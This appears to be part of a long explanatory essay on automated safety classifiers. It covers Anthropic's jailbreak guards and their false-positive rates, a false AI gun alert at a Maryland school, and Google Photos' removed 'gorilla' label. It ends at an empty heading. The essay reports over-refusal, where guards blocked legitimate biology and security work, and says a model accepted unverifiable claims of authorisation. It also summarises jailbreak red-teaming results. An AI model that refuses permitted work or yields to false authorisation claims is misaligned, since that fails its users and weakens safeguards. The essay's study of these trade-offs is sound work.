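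Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its guards Constitutional Classifiers. It originally built them to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, because a novice building a weapon would need reliable help with many steps.

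### From written rules to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden content. In the version for chemical weapons, permitted content includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while forbidden content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list is essential for limiting refusals of harmless questions.

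A language model without safety training then writes prompts for every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers translate and paraphrase the examples to produce more of them, and have a model invent new jailbreak attempts. They also add a large set of harmless text from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

This method produces labelled examples of dangerous requests without waiting for real ones. But invented text may differ from what customers write, and Anthropic's researchers later suggested that more realistic examples could improve the classifiers.

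### How a score becomes a block

The first version used an input classifier to judge the prompt and an output classifier to judge the reply as the language model wrote it. After each token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the software stopped the reply, but the user kept any text that had already appeared.

Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

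Checking every token creates many chances for a false alarm. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and four successive scores in a harmless reply are 0.02, 0.10, 0.64 and 0.30. The software stops the reply at the third token, even though the score would have dropped again. Comparing a moving average of the scores with the threshold makes this less likely. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested an average that adds half of the latest score to half of the previous average. Starting from zero, the averages are 0.01, 0.06, 0.35 and 0.32, so the reply continues. However, a harmful reply may run for a few more tokens before the average passes the threshold.

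### Results in January 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested a practical version of the classifiers on automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to under 5% (4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*). They also increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

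The paper's best-known result comes from more than 3,000 hours of attacks by human testers on an earlier prototype. About 183 people actively took part, competing for up to $15,000 by trying to make the model answer ten forbidden questions. None of their reports answered all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product, so these tests are weak evidence about the practical version. Anthropic has since reported that participants in a bug bounty programme, which pays people to find flaws, found one universal jailbreak.

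One tester of the prototype seemed to have succeeded until the researchers found a fault in the surrounding software. The output classifier had correctly flagged the reply, but the software had continued to send up to 128 tokens after the flag.

### A cheaper second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that judges each reply together with its prompt, because a reply that looks harmless alone may look harmful when read with the prompt. The single classifier worked better than the original pair but used about 50% more compute.

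To reduce the cost, they put a much simpler classifier, called a probe, in front of it. As a language model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers, which costs almost nothing because the model has already computed them. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a full classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score is then

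0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because a flag only triggers a second check. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. The probe's threshold has to be low because the full classifier never checks exchanges the probe doesn't flag.

Checking harmless traffic takes, on average, the compute of the first stage plus f times the compute of the second, where f is the share of that traffic that reaches the second stage. If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the language model, the full classifier uses 25%, and f is 5.5%, the total is 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%. Anthropic puts the real figure at roughly 1%.

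Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
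| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new design clearly uses much less computation. Its improvement in security is less certain, because at the first design's rate, testers would have found only about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but its researchers' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

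Specialists outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

### Verdicts with a category

Some guards also identify the kind of harm they detect. Llama Guard, which Meta publishes for anyone to download and run, labels text "safe" or "unsafe" and adds a category code if the label is "unsafe". A developer can then respond to each category differently, for example by blocking a request for a weapon but showing a helpline number to someone who mentions self-harm. The developer also decides whether to act on the label.

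Anthropic runs its guards on its own servers. When a guard blocks a request from a developer's software, Anthropic can now return a category label such as "cyber", "bio" or "reasoning_extraction". The developer can then distinguish a block by the guard from a refusal by the language model itself.

### What a flag leads to

Flagged requests to Anthropic's strongest models are no longer usually refused, and what happens to them depends on the product. In June 2026, the company released a single model as Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners only and as Claude Fable 5, with extra classifiers, for the public. If one of these classifiers flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and less capable Claude model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's system card, software that connects to Fable 5 directly gets a refusal unless its developer has set up a fallback.

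The action also depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives these rules for the newer Claude Opus 5.5:

| Subject of the flagged request | Default action in Anthropic's apps |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing an exploit | Claude Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with both peaceful and harmful uses | Claude Opus 5 answers |
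| Development of the most advanced language models | Claude Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | No answer |

Switching a flagged request to an older, slightly weaker model makes false positives less harmful, because the user usually still gets a useful answer. The company can therefore block more broadly. But switching also makes correct flags less protective, because someone with bad intentions can still get an answer from a capable model. The design assumes that the older model isn't capable enough to be dangerous or that its own safeguards will block the request, in which case the user gets no answer.

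After a guard switches a conversation to the weaker model, the conversation stays there until the user changes it back, and the original request may then trigger the guard again. The guards also check files, search results and stored memories, so a document that somebody else wrote can cause a switch, much as it can carry a prompt injection.

Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those flagged for biology, so some false positives cost the customer money. The company says the charge discourages coordinated attacks on the guards, and that it charges only in the categories with the lowest false-positive rates.

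Users can report a mistaken flag only if they know about it. In the original *System Card* for Fable 5, Anthropic said it would limit the model's help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. A researcher could have received a worse answer and blamed the model or the question. After the backlash described in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

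All these actions happen automatically, and any human review comes later. Users can send feedback about a mistaken flag, and developers can file an appeal. Nobody is likely to complain about a false negative, so Anthropic has to look for those itself, by paying testers and by monitoring and investigating traffic afterwards. The company also says it is refining its guards with "account trust signals", which suggests that the same words could be blocked on one account and answered on another.

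### How many legitimate users a low error rate affects

Suppose a service has a million users who each send ten requests a day. Of the 10 million requests, 100 are for help with a weapon. The guard catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless requests | 5,000 | 9,994,900 |

The guard blocks roughly 53 harmless requests for every dangerous one, so only about 2% of its blocks are correct. That may be justified if blocking prevents help with a biological weapon and the harmless requests are still answered by a slightly weaker model. It would be much harder to justify if each block also closed the user's account.

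Over 30 days, the guard wrongly blocks 150,000 requests. If these mistakes were spread randomly across users, about 14% would experience at least one. In practice, they mostly affect people whose work resembles the forbidden subject. If all of them affected the same 10,000 chemists and biologists, each would have 15 requests blocked a month. An average error rate of 0.05% can therefore include a rate of 5% for the people who most need the tool.

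Fable 5 shows how far a company may go beyond that average when it launches a more powerful model. *95% of Claude Fable 5 Sessions Put AI Safety on Trial* reports that at least 95% of the first sessions involved no switch to another model. Up to 5% may therefore have included a switch, although some of those flags were presumably correct, and a session can contain many requests. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) found that basic questions about cancer triggered the switch. An Anthropic spokesperson told the outlet that the company had felt it needed to be "overly conservative" and block most queries related to biology work.

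Months later, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research and told cybersecurity professionals to expect frequent model switches.

Published refusal rates can miss this problem. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model refused 0.09% of sensitive but legitimate test prompts without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and 0.47% with the system prompt from its consumer app. Those tests left out the real-time guards, so any prompts the guards block would add to these rates.

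### Why companies use a binary gate

A guard with two outputs can work fast enough to interrupt a reply before it is complete. It is also easy to test, because each output is either right or wrong once people have agreed on the correct label. Developers can run thousands of old attacks through a new version overnight and count how many get past it. Judging whether a long reply gives away too much is much harder, and some of the prototype's testers earned high marks with long, rambling replies that contained little useful information.

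The guard classifier is also easier to change than the language model behind it. If Anthropic wants to forbid a new subject, it can add a rule, generate examples and retrain only the classifier. Teaching the language model to refuse could affect its other abilities, and it involves the same trade-off between allowing harmful requests and refusing legitimate ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones. With a classifier, engineers can adjust this trade-off by changing a threshold, without retraining anything.

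Fable 5's guard blocked searches for security flaws in software. In July 2026, Anthropic relaxed this rule for Opus 5, allowing searches in source code, the text that programmers write, but still blocking most searches in compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that customers receive. Anthropic reasoned that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. The new rule lets many programmers check their own work, but it relies on a guess about who is asking, so it still blocks defenders who have only the compiled program.

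### Letting verified users through

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that no guard can avoid such mistakes by reading text alone. A question about how antibodies recognise a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. If both send the same text, the guard must either answer both or refuse both. Asking users to explain themselves does not help much, because anyone can claim to work in a laboratory.

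He proposes that classifiers sort the model's answers by subject and that the software then decide how to respond based on both the subject and the user's credentials. Most subjects would need no credentials. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, an independent service would confirm that the user belongs to a suitable institution. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone. In borderline cases it could answer and log the exchange for later review.

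Anthropic now does something similar. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Approved life-science organisations can use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions on biology, and Anthropic plans to relax the cybersecurity restrictions for approved users too. The card also supports Wybitul's point about unverified claims. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not check somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

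Graded access has drawbacks. Users must give up some privacy, and a scheme based on institutions favours people who belong to one. An independent security researcher or a scientist at a little-known university may have as good a reason to ask as anyone on the approved list. Approved users may still misuse the model, and an attacker who stole an approved account would face fewer restrictions than with an ordinary one. Wybitul acknowledges the privacy and unequal access problems and leaves the details of verification to future work. His paper contains no experiments, so it does not fully support the claim in its title.

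Graded access still needs an accurate classifier, because the system has to recognise a restricted subject before it can ask for credentials. If it mistakes a cancer patient's question for advanced biology, it will ask the patient for a laboratory affiliation they don't have. Graded access therefore helps professionals much more than it helps ordinary users whose questions are misclassified.

Anthropic also offers a way to use the stronger model, Mythos 5.1, that depends less on who the user is. All of its Enterprise customers can use Claude Security, which uses the model to scan their code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review. Customers don't get direct access to the model through this product. This restricts what the model can be used for, whereas a guard has to classify each request separately.

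## A false gun alert at a Maryland school

When one of Anthropic's guards flags a harmless request, the user usually gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. A false alert can do much more harm if its recipients can send armed police. On 20 October 2025, gun-detection software monitoring security video at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who was holding a bag of Doritos. Safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but police still arrived 17 minutes later, pointed guns at Allen and handcuffed him.

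The software comes from Omnilert, a Virginia company. The county's school district introduced it in 2023 and has a three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert, ending in 2027, according to The Banner, a Maryland news outlet. The software searches images from the schools' existing cameras for people and the objects around them. The district counted more than 7,000 of these cameras, and a state investigation counted 9,500.

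### From camera to police

The software either raises an alert for a possible gun or does nothing, and people decide whether to call the police. Omnilert's staff looked at the Kenwood image first. A company spokesperson said in The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* that the staff verified the image because it closely resembled a gun. They then forwarded it to the district with a short video and the camera's location.

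Staff at the district's Department of School Safety then decide whether to validate or cancel the alert. If they validate it, the department notifies the police; otherwise, nobody is supposed to do anything more. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says that other administrators also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

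A false alert should therefore have to get past two groups of reviewers before it reaches the police, but the district let alerts go out before its own reviewers had decided. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, and ten of them worked for the county police.

### The evening of 20 October

Allen and three friends were waiting outside the school for a ride home after football practice. The district published most of the times below, but the dispatch time comes from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* describes the lawsuit.

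| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant who works with schools review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:21 p.m. | The police dispatch officers |
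| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The students allege that at least six police cars came, and that officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found no gun. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that Allen later said he had wondered whether he was about to die.

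### What triggered the alert

The Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education published a report on the incident in November 2025. It concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag of chips. He was holding an item near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert's spokesperson had mentioned the way Allen held the bag, but also the lighting and the bag's colouring.

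These explanations overlap, since a hand and a bag can form a gun-like shape together. Someone could tell them apart only by running the software on altered copies of the image, such as one with the bag removed. The difference matters to students because the district had warned people not to bring objects to school that look like weapons, and this advice is little help if holding an ordinary snack at a certain angle can cause an alert.

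### Why the cancellation failed

According to The Banner's account of the inspector general's report, the principal received the alert by text, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation also came by text, and the inspector general concluded that someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could overlook it. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after police said officers had cleared the school grounds.

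A zoomed-in image could explain why someone missed the cancellation when it arrived, but it is a weaker explanation for what happened 11 minutes later, at 7:17. The students allege that the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, when the notice should already have been on the phone. One of their lawyers, Lon Engel, claims that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. The district needs a more visible notice if the principal missed it, or a rule about who may overrule its reviewers if the principal saw it and disagreed.

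On either account, the cancellation apparently left the original alert unchanged, so anyone who opened the link at 7:17 could see the same picture as at 7:04. A large "cancelled" label across the image would have been much harder to miss than a second text message.

One department validates an alert by calling the police, but a cancellation works only if all 15 recipients leave the alert alone, which the software cannot enforce. According to the district's timeline, nobody took further action "in the Omnilert system" after the cancellation, but the principal, the resource officer and the precinct communicated outside it. WMAR-2 News reports that the inspector general also warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved.

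The principal may not have known the correct procedure. A district spokesperson initially said the principal had followed protocol by contacting the resource officer, then clarified that administrators should work directly with the central security office. Investigators heard that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, citing the technology site Ars Technica, reports that Kenwood's principal had received no training on Omnilert.

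### How a possible gun became a person with a weapon

The students allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert. It showed Allen and the object in his hand, but not that three officials had examined the alert and rejected it. According to UA.News, the principal's message said the object "might not" be a weapon. The report that officers responded to left out that doubt. It described a suspicious person with a weapon, as a report from a witness who had seen a gun might have done.

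More detail in the alert might not have helped. The students allege that it carried a confidence rating of 90%, which a reader would naturally take to mean a 90% chance of a gun. But fewer than 1% of the district's alerts have required a call to the police, so the rating cannot mean that unless alerts rated at 90% are far more reliable than the rest. A principal who sees only the rating cannot tell whether they are.

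The police received the picture. In Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, a lawyer for the students says that all the officers had photographs of one of the boys holding the bag. The students allege that the officers did not review the picture before drawing their guns. Even a careful look might not have settled what it showed. Omnilert's spokesperson said that it still looked like a gun to most people, while Allen said that it looked like a bag of chips. Officers who have just heard that someone has a weapon may be more likely to see one in an unclear picture.

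### Rare mistakes and frequent alerts

Omnilert has sent the district's staff thousands of alerts since 2023. The base-rate calculation predicts a low share of real threats when guns are rare and cameras run all day. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the students' lawyers describe the inspector general's figure as a false-positive share of more than 99%. The two measurements are not quite the same, because an alert about an officer's own gun would be correct but might need no response, and some alerts that did lead to a police response may have been false.

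Engel estimates that the county gets 12 false positives a day. If he is right, each of the 9,500 cameras produces a false alert about once every 26 months. A buyer who tested the software on a few cameras for a week would probably see no false alerts.

Small mistakes by recipients add up in the same way. Suppose each false alert goes to 15 people, and each person has a one in 100,000 chance of passing it to the police after a cancellation. With 12 false alerts a day, the expected number of mistaken calls is

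12 × 15 × 0.00001 = 0.0018 per day,

or one about every 18 months. Retraining can reduce the chance that any one person makes this mistake, but it is hard to get people much below one error in 100,000. Cutting the list to five recipients would reduce the rate to one call every four and a half years without making anyone more careful.

A long list of recipients may save lives, though, because if a gun is real and the official reviewers are slow or unavailable, someone else can call the police. Sending alerts only to reviewers until they decided would have delayed the alert to everyone else at Kenwood by about two minutes, which can matter in a shooting. A compromise would be to tell other staff immediately that a review is under way, but send them the picture only if the reviewers validate the alert.

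### The dispute over whether the system worked

Two days after the incident, the district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, held a news conference about it. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* quotes her defending the program because it had sent an alert for humans to examine. Omnilert told CBS News that its involvement had ended when the event was marked as resolved, and that the system had "operated as designed". The police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had.

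Each organisation was judging its own part of the process. Omnilert's claim is the most doubtful, because the company presented human verification as a strength and its own reviewers approved a picture of a bag of chips. The company could reply that its reviewers should pass on anything uncertain and let the district decide. In that case their approval is weak evidence of a gun, and the people who receive the alerts need to know this.

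Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, told The Banner that there had been no threat to justify pointing eight guns at a 16-year-old. Judging the process by its result, as he did, is the more useful test of safety, because the detector, the reviewers and the officers can all do what they are supposed to and the system can still send armed police to a cancelled alert.

Omnilert's reply to the lawsuit is closer to the family's position. The company told WMAR-2 News that what the students went through "should not have happened" and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". But it also argued that the staff's quick cancellation showed why human review matters. The review worked at Kenwood, but its result did not reach the officers who needed it.

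### The opposite error in Nashville

Omnilert says it builds its system to flag anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. In May 2026, a student sued the company over a gun its software allegedly missed. The student was injured in January 2025, when a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and then killed himself. According to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, the student's complaint quotes a school district spokesperson who said the gunman "wasn't close enough" for an accurate reading.

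Human reviewers cannot catch a gun that the software misses, because they look only at images the software has flagged. A lower threshold might catch more guns that are far from the camera, but it would also produce more false alerts, and no threshold helps if the gun is out of the camera's view.

Under Elkan's rule for setting thresholds, a low threshold makes sense if a false alert wastes only a few minutes of staff time. The Kenwood incident shows that the estimated harm must also include the chance that an alert leads to an armed confrontation, multiplied by the harm of one. According to the students, an officer thanked them for not running away because running "would have been a real problem".

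### Whether the software treats Black students differently

Allen and his three friends are Black. The inspector general had received complaints that the software targeted students of colour and disadvantaged students, but found that it "did not show any bias". The office reasoned that the software analyses a moving object, not a person's race or gender. The district similarly argues that all alerts are based on objects rather than individuals.

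Software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about one racial group than another. A camera image includes the hand as well as the object, and skin tone affects the contrast between them, especially in poor light. If a detector learned from too few images of dark-skinned hands, it might mistake a phone for a gun more often when a Black student holds the phone. If it gave two false alerts per million images of white students and six per million images of Black students, its false alert rate would be three times as high for Black students.

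Testers could look for such a gap by filming people with different skin tones holding the same objects in the same positions and light, then comparing the false alerts. Reasoning about the software's inputs can't show whether the gap exists.

Davis told WMAR-2 News that he expects the system to raise a false alert for a Black person walking a dog on school property but not for a white woman doing the same. One false alert is not enough to support that prediction. He also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police if the students had been white. When a reporter asked Engel a similar question, Engel answered, "Probably not." This is a separate issue because it concerns people's decisions, and it would remain even if the detector had equal error rates for Black and white people. If police are more likely to treat Black teenagers as dangerous, the same false alert exposes them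 to more harm.

### Retraining, another alert and a lawsuit

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train executive staff and police twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. It also told administrators to take any concerns directly to senior district officials.

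On 7 November, Omnilert flagged a possible weapon at Parkville High School, in the same county. Police moved students and searched the building but found no threat, according to *AI alert system that mistook student’s Doritos for a gun shuts down* (Gwilliam, 2025). The school's principal said police had ordered the search as a precaution.

The Kenwood students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. They allege unlawful searches, false arrest and negligence, among other claims, and no court has ruled on them. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their claim that officials introduced the technology with "no standards or protocols" to protect students from false alerts. The students want damages and an order barring the district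 from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

Their lawyers also use the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* to propose changes. Software would record every cancellation in the police dispatch system, and dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone. Officers would learn when a call came from an AI alert. Nobody could override a cancellation unless designated reviewers agreed.

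These proposals would probably have prevented the Kenwood response, because the dispatcher would have found the cancellation that the principal had missed. But they could also lead a dispatcher to mistake a witness's report of a real gun for a false alert that staff at the same school had cancelled minutes earlier. A cancellation should therefore stop people from acting again on the same image, but it should not delay the response to new evidence.

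### Maryland's study of weapon detection

A Maryland law passed in 2025 requires a two-year study of how schools detect weapons and report them to the police. The Maryland Center for School Safety's interim report, *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (December 2025), covers all 24 of the state's school districts. Four districts used AI to search camera footage for weapons, and another six were considering it.

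Price may explain some of the interest in AI video analysis. Districts reported average set-up costs of about $3,000 per school, plus $100 to $300 per camera each year. A walk-through detector with AI cost about $100,000, and each entrance needed several staff. However, the centre found that none of the systems was completely accurate and that a person must verify every alert. Some companies charge extra for this check.

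Seven districts told the centre that their detection systems, which include metal detectors, had made schools safer. The centre found no definitive research showing that such systems reduce incidents. Julian Jones, a Baltimore County councilman, said officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped to prevent "bad outcomes", but the district's statement includes no details of them.

The interim report also says that several people usually receive and follow up on each video alert "for redundancy". This protects against one reviewer missing a real gun, but at Kenwood it gave a cancelled alert another way to reach the police. The centre's final report, due by 1 December 2026, will include recommendations and evaluations of the technology's effectiveness and bias.

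## Google Photos and the removed gorilla label

Google responded to a mistaken "gorilla" label in its photo app by removing the label, whereas Baltimore County responded to a mistaken gun alert by retraining the people who receive alerts. Google Photos, which the company released as a separate app in May 2015, stores people's pictures, sorts them by what they show and lets their owners search them. A wrong label there only puts a picture in the wrong group, so the harm came from the word itself and not from any action that followed.

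### The labels of June 2015

On 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer, noticed that Google Photos had sorted his pictures into categories. It had recognised his brother's graduation, but it had labelled a series of pictures of him and a friend at a concert "gorillas". Alciné and his friend are Black. In WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), he said that people have long used the comparison to demean Black people, and that of all the derogatory terms, the app had used this one.

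He complained on Twitter, and Google dealt with the label within 14 hours. In a tweet reproduced by Android Authority, he said the app applied the label only to photos of him and that friend together. The model therefore got many other pictures of him right, and a small test before the launch could easily have missed the error.

Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to The Express Tribune's *Google apologises after photo app tags black couple as 'gorillas'* (2015). ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) reports that Yonatan Zunger, the company's chief social architect, added that the software had labelled people of all races as dogs. He gave no figures for either mistake. Labelling a Black person a gorilla echoes centuries of racist abuse, unlike labelling a white person a dog. Labelled pictures don't teach a classifier that difference,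 so it treats the two errors much the same.

A Google executive announced that Google Photos would stop applying the gorilla label to groups of photos. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* also quotes his promise of "longer-term fixes" to handle words that need care in photos of people and to recognize dark-skinned faces better. PetaPixel reports Google's explanation that its training data had included too few photos of Black people.

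### What removal did to the model

After Google removed the "gorilla" label, the app could not apply it to a photo of a person, however badly the model misclassified the photo. Retraining could have made the error rarer but could not have ruled it out.

Deleting the "gorilla" label, like deleting any other label, did not change what the model had learned, and the software might then apply the label with the next-highest score. If that label is "chimpanzee", the result is just as insulting, so similar labels may have to be deleted too.

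The removal also made the error harder for users and critics to study. In June 2015, anyone could see it in a screenshot. After the removal, a search for "gorilla" would return no results whether or not the model still confused Black people with gorillas, and only Google could look at the model's scores.

### WIRED's test in 2018

WIRED, a technology magazine, tested the app again in early 2018 with a collection of 40,000 images, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The app was good at finding animals, including pandas and poodles. But searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, while "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" returned results, according to Đuđić Kalinin in *There, I fixed it*. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked "gorilla" since 2015 and now also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

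WIRED also searched for people by race. "African American" produced a picture of a grazing antelope, and "black man" and "black woman" produced black-and-white photographs of people of the right gender.

MIT Technology Review's *Google Photos Still Has a Problem with Gorillas* (2018) notes that Cloud Vision, the image-recognition service Google sells to businesses, still labelled gorillas correctly. Google therefore had software that could recognise a gorilla and chose to withhold the label in Google Photos. MIT Technology Review took this as a sign that the removal was a public relations move. A more charitable explanation is that Cloud Vision sends its labels to a software developer, who can filter them, whereas Google Photos showed them directly to the people in the pictures. Cloud Vision's correct labels on gorillas do not show how often it mislabelled people.

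### The New York Times test in 2023

Five years later, *The New York Times* used far fewer images, 44 of people, animals and objects, but tested four companies' products. PetaPixel gives the results for Google and Apple. The available account of the other two companies' results is prog.world's *Why Google and Apple Photo Search Can't Find Monkeys*, a less reliable summary of the same test.

| Product | Searches for other animals | Search for gorillas |
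|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Found cats and kangaroos | Nothing |
| Apple Photos | Found most animals | Only pictures containing the word, such as one of Gorilla Tape |
| Microsoft OneDrive | Nothing for any animal tried | Nothing |
| Amazon Photos | Found them, with too many results | Almost all the primates in the collection |

OneDrive's empty result is not evidence of a block, because OneDrive could not find any animals. Amazon's result shows that a company could leave the search on if it accepted imprecise results. The test was too small to show whether Amazon's software ever returned a photo of a person.

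Google Photos also returned nothing for baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys, although the collection included primates. WIRED's searches for baboons and orangutans had returned results in 2018, so Google seems to have extended the block since then. The two tests used different pictures and would be weak evidence on their own, but Google's explanation supports this conclusion. A spokesman said the company prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

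Apple declined to comment. Before the test, *Suggested searches in Apple Photos* (2019) had already reported that a search for "gorilla" returned nothing in a library that contained gorillas. It also reported that other common words sometimes returned nothing, so the failed search alone could not show whether Apple had blocked the word or the search feature worked poorly.

### Signs that the confusion persisted

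The best outside evidence comes from Google's business service, where the labels remained visible. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, submitted a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer, and the service labelled it "gun". When the testers put a light overlay on the same hand, the label changed to "tool".

Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a later AlgorithmWatch test with cartoon characters. Darkening a character's skin was usually enough to make the service label the character as an animal. One picture of darker-skinned characters got the label "Mammals", while a similar picture with lighter skin did not. Humans are mammals, but Google appeared to use the label only for animals. Similarly, an iPhone labelled only the darker characters "Animals", although it had also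 given that label to a white colleague's children.

These were a handful of pictures, mostly drawings, and AlgorithmWatch did not measure an error rate. The results also came from a different product, so they do not prove that the model in Google Photos had the same fault. They do show how a classifier can still confuse people with animals after the label "gorilla" is removed, by applying a broader label that has not been removed.

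### The argument for removing the label

Very few people need to search their own photographs for gorillas, and a false label can hurt someone badly. Google Photos also handles so many pictures that even tiny error rates matter. Aspinall (2024) reports in *Improved search in Google Photos* that nearly half a billion people search the service every month. If 500 million people each added ten pictures of people a month, an error rate of one in 100 million would produce 50 false labels a month. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than that, testers would need to run the classifier on about 300 million pictures of people without a mistake.

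Nobody knew how to train such a model in 2015. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who later worked on the Predictor described above, told WNYC that a machine might need thousands or millions of examples to learn about every kind of offensive error. He said a company that used the technology had to "deal with the fact that there will be mistakes".

Instead of removing the label, Google could have raised the probability threshold for applying it. Under Elkan's rule, if a false gorilla label is 10,000 times as harmful as a missed gorilla, the app should apply the label only when its probability exceeds about 99.99%. A model's probability estimates are rarely reliable enough for a threshold that high. As the harm of a false label grows, the threshold approaches 100%, which in effect removes the label. Google did use a threshold to address the thermometer error. It kept the "gun" label but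 now displays it only when the software's confidence is very high, presumably because some business customers need to find guns.

Another option is to block ape labels only in pictures that contain a person, which is close to what the executive's 2015 remark about careful words suggested. Pictures of gorillas in the wild would keep their label. But the software would first have to detect the person, which it failed to do in the original error. If the person detector also does badly on dark-skinned faces, the rule would fail the people it is meant to protect.

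### The argument against leaving it removed

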